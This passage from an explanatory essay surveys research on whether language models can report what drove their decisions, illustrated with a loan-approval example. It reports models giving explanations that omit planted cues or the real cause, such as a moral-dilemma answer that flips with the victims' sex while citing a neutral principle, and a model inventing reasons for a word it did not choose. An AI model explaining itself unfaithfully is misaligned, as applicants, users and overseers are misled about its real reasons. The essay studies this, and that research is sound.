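| Charts | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Chatbot users who had the full system were also better at questions the explanation could answer, so the improvement seems to be real and not just the result of learning to answer "cannot tell" more often. Some of it may have come from extra practice, since the group without a chatbot asked no questions and spent less time on the study.

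This experiment is more relevant to applicants than most because the participants were lay people working out what an explanation meant for someone like them. It measured how well they understood the explanation but did not test whether they would judge recommendations better or choose better ways to improve their score. Even with the full system, they got more than a third of the questions that the explanation could not answer wrong.

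### Time, effort and low stakes

Giving users a more active part takes time. In the Delft study, people who used the language model spent 40 minutes longer than people with AI-only support. If all the extra time went on the ten applications, that is four minutes each, or about 67 hours for a bank with 1,000 applications. The bank would gain little from those hours if its officers still over-relied on the AI. For the clinicians in Norway, the time spent replaying part of a three-minute video matters little compared with missing the chance to treat a child early.

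Miller accepts much of this objection. He proposes evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider, and he thinks recommendations may be better for decisions at scale. He admits that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. He also expects evaluative AI to be less popular because it demands more effort, but Lai and colleagues' participants found the AI more useful after giving input, despite the greater mental demand.

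The tests support the claim that the usual format leaves people with questions they can't ask. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, 77.5% of the questions people asked the chatbots could not be answered from the explanation on the screen. This is a limitation of a fixed display more than of feature-based explanations, since the chatbots in both credit studies also used SHAP scores.

The claim that users are passive is true only of some people in some settings. The Norwegian clinicians examined predictions closely once they had a way to do so, and the credit card interviewees reasoned actively about what they saw, although they made mistakes.

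The evidence that passivity causes errors is weak. Cognitive forcing tests this claim most directly, and it reduced over-reliance only slightly. The Delft participants worked harder and still relied too much on the AI. Lai and colleagues' second group made better decisions without doing anything extra. The highlights they saw gave them useful information about the reviews, which may matter more than how active people are. None of these studies tested the central prediction of evaluative AI, because none compared a system that withholds its recommendation and gives evidence on both sides with one that only recommends.

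## Whether language models can say what drove their recommendations

If the bank's AI is a language model, the loan officer can ask it why it recommended refusal. The answer may be more helpful than a list of features, because prose can explain how the applicant's debt and short employment record combine, and she can ask follow-up questions. But the model learned to write from text that includes people's explanations of their decisions, so it could give sensible reasons even if something else had caused the recommendation. Psychologists have found that people also give sensible reasons for decisions that had other causes.

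### How people explain their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence suggesting that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People were sometimes unaware of what had influenced them, of their own response, or that one had caused the other. They based their explanations on general theories about causes or on how plausible a particular cause seemed.

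Reports can still be accurate under this account. A loan officer who says she refused an application because of debt may well be right, since debt is a plausible reason and often the real one. But a colleague who hadn't watched her decide could have made the same guess.

Experiments on choice blindness show that people can give convincing but false reasons for their choices. In the original experiment, by Johansson and colleagues, participants looked at 15 pairs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but for three of the pairs used a card trick to hand them the rejected face instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and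 Children*. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had, so those features can't have been why they chose the other one.

The reasons people gave for swapped faces also sounded like the reasons they gave for faces they had actually chosen. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes comparisons that found no significant difference between the two sets of reasons in measures such as certainty, specificity and emotionality. Researchers have since found choice blindness in consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

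These experiments show that people can invent reasons without realising it, but not how often they do so in ordinary life. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents pupil and behavioural measurements as evidence that people detect some swaps without reporting them. The wider dispute over verbal reports is decades old. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data when combined with other evidence.

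When a language model explains a recommendation, a plausible guess often looks identical to a true report, so a good test needs a cause that the model could not guess.

### Planted influences

One solution is to plant the cause. Applied to loans, the test would work like this:

1. Ask the model for a recommendation on each of many applications.
2. Ask again in a new conversation, adding an irrelevant cue, such as a note that a senior colleague expects the application to fail.
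3. Select the cases in which the cue changed the recommendation.
4. Check whether the model's explanations of those recommendations mention the cue.

If two versions of a prompt differ only in a cue and the model's recommendation changes, the cue probably caused the change, although a model's answers can also vary by chance. An explanation that cites only income and debt leaves out the cue.

Turpin and colleagues used planted cues in a 2023 paper whose title gives the result, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as evidence that written reasoning does not always reflect what guided the answer.

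These tests may be losing their value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer models are less susceptible to such cues, which leaves researchers with few cases to examine. Suppose a cue changes 60 of a model's recommendations and 12 of the explanations mention it, a rate of 20%. If the cue changes only five of a newer model's recommendations and one explanation mentions it, the rate is again 20%, but one mention more or fewer would make it 40% or zero. Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

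A model that ignores planted cues is harder to mislead, but its explanations are not necessarily more complete. It could disregard the senior colleague's note and still base its recommendation partly on the applicant's address without saying so.

Mayne and colleagues found an omission of this sort without planting anything. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle can't account for both answers. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

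Tests with planted cues measure whether a model mentions an influence unprompted, not whether it could report the influence accurately if asked.

### Reports of known weights

Plunkett and colleagues tested this by giving models arbitrary preferences and then asking about them. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini:

1. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. Each choice involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute got a random weight from −100 to +100.
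2. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character. The weights never appeared in this training data.
3. They had the models make 50 new choices for each character and calculated from these the weights that the models had actually learned to use.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.
5. They compared the reported weights with the learned ones.

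The models couldn't use common sense to guess the weights, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They also couldn't infer the weights from their choices, because they had made those in other conversations.

The table shows the correlation between reported and learned weights. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

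| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the training on choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models could only guess, and their guesses were almost unrelated to the learned weights. Training on choices alone made the reports moderately accurate. After the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations between reported and learned weights rose to about 0.75 for the other half. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite from similar studies of people is about 0.80.

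A correlation of this size still allows serious mistakes. Suppose a model's true weights are 20 for income, −40 for debt and 60 for years employed, the same proportions as in the loan formula. A report of 50, −50 and 10 would have a correlation of about 0.68 with these weights, but it would rank years employed last, even though that factor matters most. An applicant who relied on the report would concentrate on income or debt instead of years employed.

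The further training also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This test is closer to ordinary use, since developers don't deliberately give commercial models random preference weights. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense could shape both a model's choices and its reports.

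### Stored knowledge and observation

A report of what drove a decision can be accurate without coming from observation of that decision. A loan officer might know from years of experience that she is strict about debt, and cite debt whenever someone asks why she refused a loan. She would usually be right, but she would also cite debt if she had refused someone because of their address.

Language models might work the same way. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether their models had introspected, and they acknowledge that the training on choices could also have taught the models to describe themselves accurately. A similar doubt applies to the finding by Betley and colleagues that models trained to take risks then described themselves as risk-seeking. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent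 its own internal states, and accurate reports alone cannot establish that it does. Tests of whether models can detect changes to those states address this question more directly.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside models for the source of accurate reports. They call a report grounded if the process it describes causes the report, and count it as introspection only if it is accurate and grounded.

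When they repeated the training on choices with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. Early in this model's training, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, while its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. Later these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report anything.

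Atkinson and colleagues think the difference depends on where the model stores the preferences. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Removing parts of the added training layer by layer suggested that the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier by the time the reports became accurate. At that earlier point, the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words may have been able to use them. In a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported poorly, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much more accurate.

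The researchers also scored how much each part of the added training contributed to the models' choices and, separately, to their reports. They used a method related to Integrated Gradients, applied to the model's internals instead of its inputs. In 32 models that reported accurately, the two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in 32 models that made equally good choices but reported badly. This suggests that models that report accurately tend to use some of the same weights to choose and to report.

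The ranges of the two groups overlap, so the method can't establish whether a particular model's reports are grounded. A model with accurate reports but a low similarity score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but come from some other mechanism. The experiment also used simple preferences with five attributes, and the reasons for a recommendation on a real loan file would rarely be so simple.

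### Predicting one's own answers

Another test of self-knowledge is whether a model has privileged access, meaning it can use information about itself that an observer with the same inputs can't. If the model is no better at describing itself than that observer, the officer could get an explanation at least as good from the observer.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with other models' predictions of the same behaviour. They recorded a model's responses to many prompts and trained it to answer questions about responses it had not yet given, such as "What would the second character of your response be?" They trained a second model on the same facts about the first, then tested both on new sets of prompts.

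Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. Likewise, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More training examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

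Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that comparing two different models is a poor test of privileged access. A woman can probably predict what her identical twin will order in a restaurant better than a stranger can, but she has no access to her twin's mind. Llama might similarly predict Llama's answers well because the predictor and the target respond in similar ways. To show privileged access, a model has to predict its own answers better than a near copy of it can.

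Song and colleagues made this comparison with 21 openly available models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. They measured each model's grammatical knowledge directly, by comparing the probabilities it assigned to a correct sentence and an incorrect one. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model has access to its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near copy's probabilities.

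The researchers found no evidence that models have special access to their own probabilities when they answer questions about grammar. The more alike two models were, the more closely one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but a model's answers didn't match its own probabilities detectably better than this similarity would predict. The models answered the grammar questions well, so misunderstanding the questions can't explain the result.

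The two studies can both be right, because Binder and colleagues found that models predicted themselves poorly before special training, and Song and colleagues gave their models no such training. Binder and colleagues also retrained GPT-4o on another model's answers, and its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4% against 21.7%). This suggests that it was not just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier. But none of these comparisons involved a near copy, so they do not answer the objection.

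Even if the advantage is real, it may not help models explain their recommendations. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally working out its response and then extracting the requested detail. This process would let a model predict its recommendation without identifying what drove it. It would also explain why their models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a whole review is too long to work out this way.

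In the test closest to an officer's question, Llama predicted its own behavior no better than GPT-4o did. Binder and colleagues trained both models to predict whether a user's follow-up, such as "Are you sure?", would make Llama change its answer. Llama's predictions were right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o's were right 76.5% of the time.

Some researchers use a weaker definition of introspection that does not require privileged access. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts an accurate report as introspection if the internal state it describes helped cause the report. In the paper's example, a model infers its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, from a sentence it has just written.

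Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that someone who learns from a thermometer that they have a fever has not introspected. For them, introspection requires a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested whether four models could report their own sampling temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. Other models judged a model's temperature at least as well as the model itself did. Temperature is a hard test, because the software applies it after the network has calculated its word probabilities. But a model asked to explain a loan recommendation can likewise infer its explanation from the file and its own answer, both of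 which the loan officer can also read.

### Whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model

An explanation could be useful without any privileged access. If the officer reads that debt was the main reason for a refusal, she should be better able to predict what the model would recommend for a similar applicant with less debt. Mayne and colleagues measure faithfulness this way. An observer sees a case and the model's answer, and predicts its answer to a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. The improvement, as a share of the largest possible improvement, is

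gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer predicts 80 out of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 86 with them, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30%. Going from 40 correct predictions to 58 is also a gain of 30%, because the explanations again remove three in ten of the mistakes. A gain of zero means the explanations made no difference, and a negative gain means they misled the observer.

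The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The two cases in a pair usually came from real records and differed in at most two features. Five language models, including some of the 18, acted as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain for each subject ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Part of the shortfall from 100% was unavoidable because models sometimes give different answers to the same question.

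About 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers made a wrong prediction after reading them. In the income-prediction task, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not, so the problem was not mainly concealed bias.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models had drawn on self-knowledge. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model that came from another family and had given the same answer.

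| Family of models explained | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But explanations from a model that had played no part in the decision provided around nine-tenths of the gain, so a well-informed guess was nearly as good as the decision-maker's own account. The objection about near copies also applies to the remaining advantage, since every substitute explanation came from a model in a different family. A near copy might have explained the answer equally well because it would have weighed the evidence in the same way.

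Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and language models to predict how a model would answer altered versions of yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The model's explanations improved the predictions of both. The average improvement was about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, which had predicted better without explanations. The size of the improvement also depended heavily on how the researchers altered the questions.

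In that study, reasons written after the answer helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning written before it. An explanation of why Aristotle did not use a laptop mainly reveals facts that the model treats as true, which an observer can apply to a related question. The explanation can be useful in this way even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

A high gain can also hide an important omission. Suppose a model refuses applicants who have high debts and applicants who live in a certain district, but its explanations mention only debt. An observer predicts 70 out of 100 answers correctly without the explanations and 85 with them, and the remaining 15 mistakes all involve the district. The explanations eliminate 15 of the 30 mistakes, so the gain is 50%. That is higher than any model's overall gain in Mayne and colleagues' study, even though the explanations leave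 out the district, which a regulator would probably care about most. If few test cases had changed the district, the gain would have been even higher.

### Asking the model or measuring it

Attributions and self-reports can both answer the question "Which factors counted?" SHAP's scores are calculated from the model's outputs, so debt doesn't get a high score just because it sounds like a good reason for refusing a loan. A self-report could cite debt for that reason alone. Self-reports also rarely state a baseline, so an applicant told "Your income was the main problem" has to guess whether the comparison is with the average applicant or with people who narrowly passed.

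Self-reports have advantages too. An attribution can cover only the features someone has defined in advance, and defining them is easy for three figures but hard for a long letter from the applicant. A self-report might mention an unexplained gap in the letter that nobody had thought to test. It can also describe how factors combined, which a single score per feature can't.

When people have access to the model, measuring what drives its recommendations is usually more reliable than asking it. Plunkett and colleagues judged the accuracy of models' reports by comparing them with weights calculated from the models' choices. They suggest that self-reports could supply hypotheses for researchers to investigate. The loan officer can use them in the same way. If the model cites debt, she can lower the debt in the file and ask for a new recommendation in a separate conversation, so that the model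 can't adjust its answer to fit its earlier one.

The applicant usually can't run this check, and fluent prose makes it easy to forget that anyone needs to. American credit law requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal, but a lender that copied the model's paragraph into a refusal notice would be giving reasons it had not verified. It could instead calculate the reasons with separate software and use a language model only to put them into words, as the credit chatbots did with SHAP scores. The paragraph would then summarize a measurement instead of being a self-report, and the lender could compare it with the numbers before sending it.

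## Whether language models can detect their own internal states

A language model that gives debt as its reason for recommending refusal may have observed its own processing, recalled a general fact about itself, or made a plausible guess. Asking it more questions won't show which it did, because the answers could also be guesses.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description was clearly a guess, because it included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini couldn't do. The most likely explanation is that Gemini was imitating human writers in its training text. Most invented reports don't contain such an obvious mistake.

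To test whether a language model can detect its own internal states, researchers alter its activations, the numbers each layer computes for every word or piece of a word, without changing the prompt. They know what they changed, and nothing in the prompt reveals it. If the model's report of its state then changes to match, the altered activations must have influenced the report.

### Planting a concept

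Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this method, called concept injection, on Anthropic's Claude models. For the concept "bread", it works like this:

1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
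3. Add the bread pattern to the activations at one layer, starting just before the question.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. Compare the answers with those from control trials, which have no injection.

An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because the injected pattern also makes the model more likely to write the concept's word, such as "bread". The model could then notice the odd word in its own answer and infer that someone had interfered. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then changed its answer.

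Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the publicly released models raised a false alarm in 100 control trials, although some unreleased versions trained to avoid refusing requests often did. The injections had not simply made the model more likely to answer yes in general. When Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, the model did not answer yes more often.

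Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking for reasons. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, filled in the answer for it with a word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the activation pattern for "bread" while the model processed the earlier sentence, it was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for thinking of bread. The claim of intention depended on a real internal state, but the explanation was false, like the reasons people give in choice blindness experiments for a photograph they did not choose.

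### Definitions of introspection

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the model describes its internal state correctly.
- Grounding: the description depends on that state and would change if the state did. A model that calls itself a language model because its developers trained it to is accurate, but its description is not grounded.
- Internality: the state influences the description directly, without passing through the model's own output. A model that rereads its strange answers and concludes that someone has tampered with it fails this condition.
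- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as a state of its own before reporting it. Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and add the likeliest next word without having recognised anything.

Concept injection tests the first three conditions fairly directly but provides only indirect evidence for the fourth. A push towards the word "bread" shouldn't by itself make the model answer "yes", so Lindsey argues that the model must have recognised something unusual before answering, but acknowledges that the experiments do not show this recognition directly.

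Comsa and Shanahan require only that a self-report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes, so a model that infers its temperature setting from its own writing meets their definition but fails Lindsey's third condition. They chose a modest definition partly because some philosophers doubt that even people observe their own minds directly. On this view, people understand themselves much as they understand others, by interpreting behavior.

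Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the model represents another of its own representations. They illustrate the difference with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold. The rule's reports could be accurate, grounded and internal, but it doesn't monitor its own states in any interesting sense.

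A loan officer could use a model's reports about its internal states even if they didn't involve second-order computation, but she would need to know what triggers them.

### Noticing without naming

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated concept injection with 821 concepts on two of the largest openly available models. The percentages for detection and naming exclude incoherent answers.

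| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection, at the best layer | 54% | 32% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 14% | 13% |
| False alarms in control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 75% | 21% |

When the models guessed the injected concept wrongly, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant words. If they could partly identify the concept, their wrong guesses should tend to be related to it, such as "vodka" for "whiskey". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They think that when a model does name the right concept, the injected pattern is pushing it towards that word.

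Two further experiments with Qwen support this. When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in a middle or late layer. Wrong guesses also came sooner, after about 12 words, compared with an average of 15 to 43 words for correct ones, depending on the layer. This would be expected if the pattern needs time to overcome a default guess.

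Some of the reported injections may not be real detections. In many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a setting where it distinguished the two, it claimed on 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and on 16% it answered yes when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so the researchers still think the detection is real at such settings.

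In lending, the equivalent of "apple" might be debt, a common and unsurprising reason for a refusal.

### Trials that manipulate only the prompt

Every trial with an injection is also an unusual trial, so Lindsey's experiment can't show whether the model detects the injection or the unusualness. To separate these, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection whose prompts began with a series of commands such as "You are obsessed with sushi." They tested five open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect and alter. The table shows how often three of them reported an injected thought when the only other option was to report that nothing had happened.

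| | Nothing changed | Concept injected | Prompt manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The other two, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, detected injections with few false alarms, but they mistook manipulated prompts for injections. This version of the test is a little unfair because the models had no way to report a manipulated prompt. The commands also told them to bring up the concept in every response, and claiming an injection let them name it.

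Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version with a third option, prompt manipulation, and the models still could not reliably tell injections from prompt manipulation. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 40% of real injections correctly and called 38% of them prompt manipulation. Its reports could come from a general sensitivity to anything irregular. The researchers do not conclude that the models lack introspection. A person can know they are anxious without knowing whether the cause is bad news or too much coffee, and a model might likewise represent its state without knowing what caused it.

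Singh and colleagues also re-examined a task in which models seemed to read their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences about everyday actions into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones, which it did well. But Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did at least as well using only the representations of the words before the model's layers had processed them, so the model could have succeeded by using what the sentences in each group had in common. When they based the labels on an aspect of the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the more common label.

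### Parts of the model that produce the report

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the components responsible for these reports in Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). They found that, by default, the model denies detecting an injected concept, and that an injection activates internal features that suppress this denial. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

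The training that turns a model into an assistant seems to both create and limit its ability to detect injections. Before this training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterwards, it raised no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections at one setting. Removing an internal pattern associated with refusing requests raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Models may therefore be able to detect more than they normally report, perhaps because their developers have trained them to deny having thoughts.

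*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that is easier to score. The model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must give the affected word's label or answer "none". The researchers score only the first thing it outputs, so it can't get clues from its own answer.

| | Gave the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without an injection |
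|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The results somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Performance also depended on the labels. When the labels were digits in a random order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

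Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In each model, 32 "gate heads", less than 5% of the total, affected whether it reported a position. One or two "router heads" affected which position it reported. The researchers tested this by intervening on the heads:

- Replacing the gate heads' outputs with their outputs from a run without an injection made the model answer "none" more often, even though the injection was still there.
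- Making the router heads attend to a different word often made the model report that word's position instead, although this effect was weaker in Gemma.

This is strong evidence of grounding, and it partly answers the objection from Singh and colleagues, because a model with only a general sense that something is wrong could not tell which of ten words was affected. The models rarely reported the concept's position when it was written in the text as an ordinary word instead of injected. But one odd word is a much milder manipulation than a page of commands about sushi, and the models never had to identify the concept.

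The rest of the disagreement is about definitions. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues argue that a circuit that turns a disturbance into a position label could still be an elaborate version of the threshold rule.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, avoids this dispute by training models to report ordinary internal states that can be checked. Some models send each word to a few of many small networks, called experts. Geiping's models learned to report, for example, which expert a layer had ranked highest for the word "cat". This shows that training can give a model access to facts about its own processing. However, knowing which expert had handled the word "debt" would not help an applicant.

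### Tools that put internal states into words

Instead of asking a model about its internal states, researchers can use a separate tool to describe them. Natural language autoencoders, which researchers at Anthropic developed, do this with two modified copies of the model. One copy turns the activations at a single layer into a short description in English. The other copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate, which the developers measure with the score

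1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average activations)

If guessing the average gives a squared error of 100 and the reconstruction gives 30, the score is 0.7. The versions for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a high score shows that the description contains enough information to identify the internal state, but not that the description is true or explains what the state does. Suppose most applicants with high debts apply through a bank's Leeds branch. The description "application from the Leeds branch" might be enough to reconstruct the activations, even if those activations affect the recommendation only because they represent debt. An officer who read the description would wrongly suspect that the branch had affected the recommendation.

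A better test is to change the state and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld describe an earlier experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers thought the model first worked out "Texas" and then "Austin". When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

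The developers of natural language autoencoders ran a similar check. While Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the tool's description indicated that Claude planned to end a line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests show that a state influences the output, but point out that the tests don't establish what that state is. A state described as a belief might be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards a particular answer.

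Descriptions can still provide useful leads. Some descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating English-speaking users as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data. Anthropic advises looking for themes in the descriptions instead of relying on single claims, and confirming findings by other methods.

### From planted concepts to loan decisions

Suppose a bank wants its model to report when something improper has influenced a recommendation. Even a detector as good as Opus 4.1 at its best setting would offer little reassurance when it reported nothing. If half of 100 recommendations were affected and the model detected 20% of those with no false alarms, it would flag ten. Of the other 90, 40 would also be affected, so the absence of a flag would lower the chance of a problem only from 50% to 44%.

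A model's report of a problem is less informative if problems are rare, as they may be. Finding no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If ten of a bank's 10,000 recommendations were affected, the model would correctly flag two and might wrongly flag up to 300.

These calculations also assume that the model can detect an improper influence as easily as an injected concept. In Lindsey's main experiment, he told the model what to look for, and the concept was unrelated to the conversation. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", two of 50 answers suggested introspection. A model that routinely marked down applicants from a certain district might have nothing unusual to detect, because the bias would be part of its normal processing.

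Explaining a recommendation also takes more than detecting a state. The applicant's income is in the file, so the model will probably represent it whether or not it affects the recommendation. Reporting "I am representing a low income" could be accurate and still give the wrong reason for the refusal. The model would have to detect how the income affected its recommendation, and none of the injection experiments tested whether models can do this. Atkinson and colleagues came closer by testing reports of decision weights, but only for simple preferences they had trained into the model.
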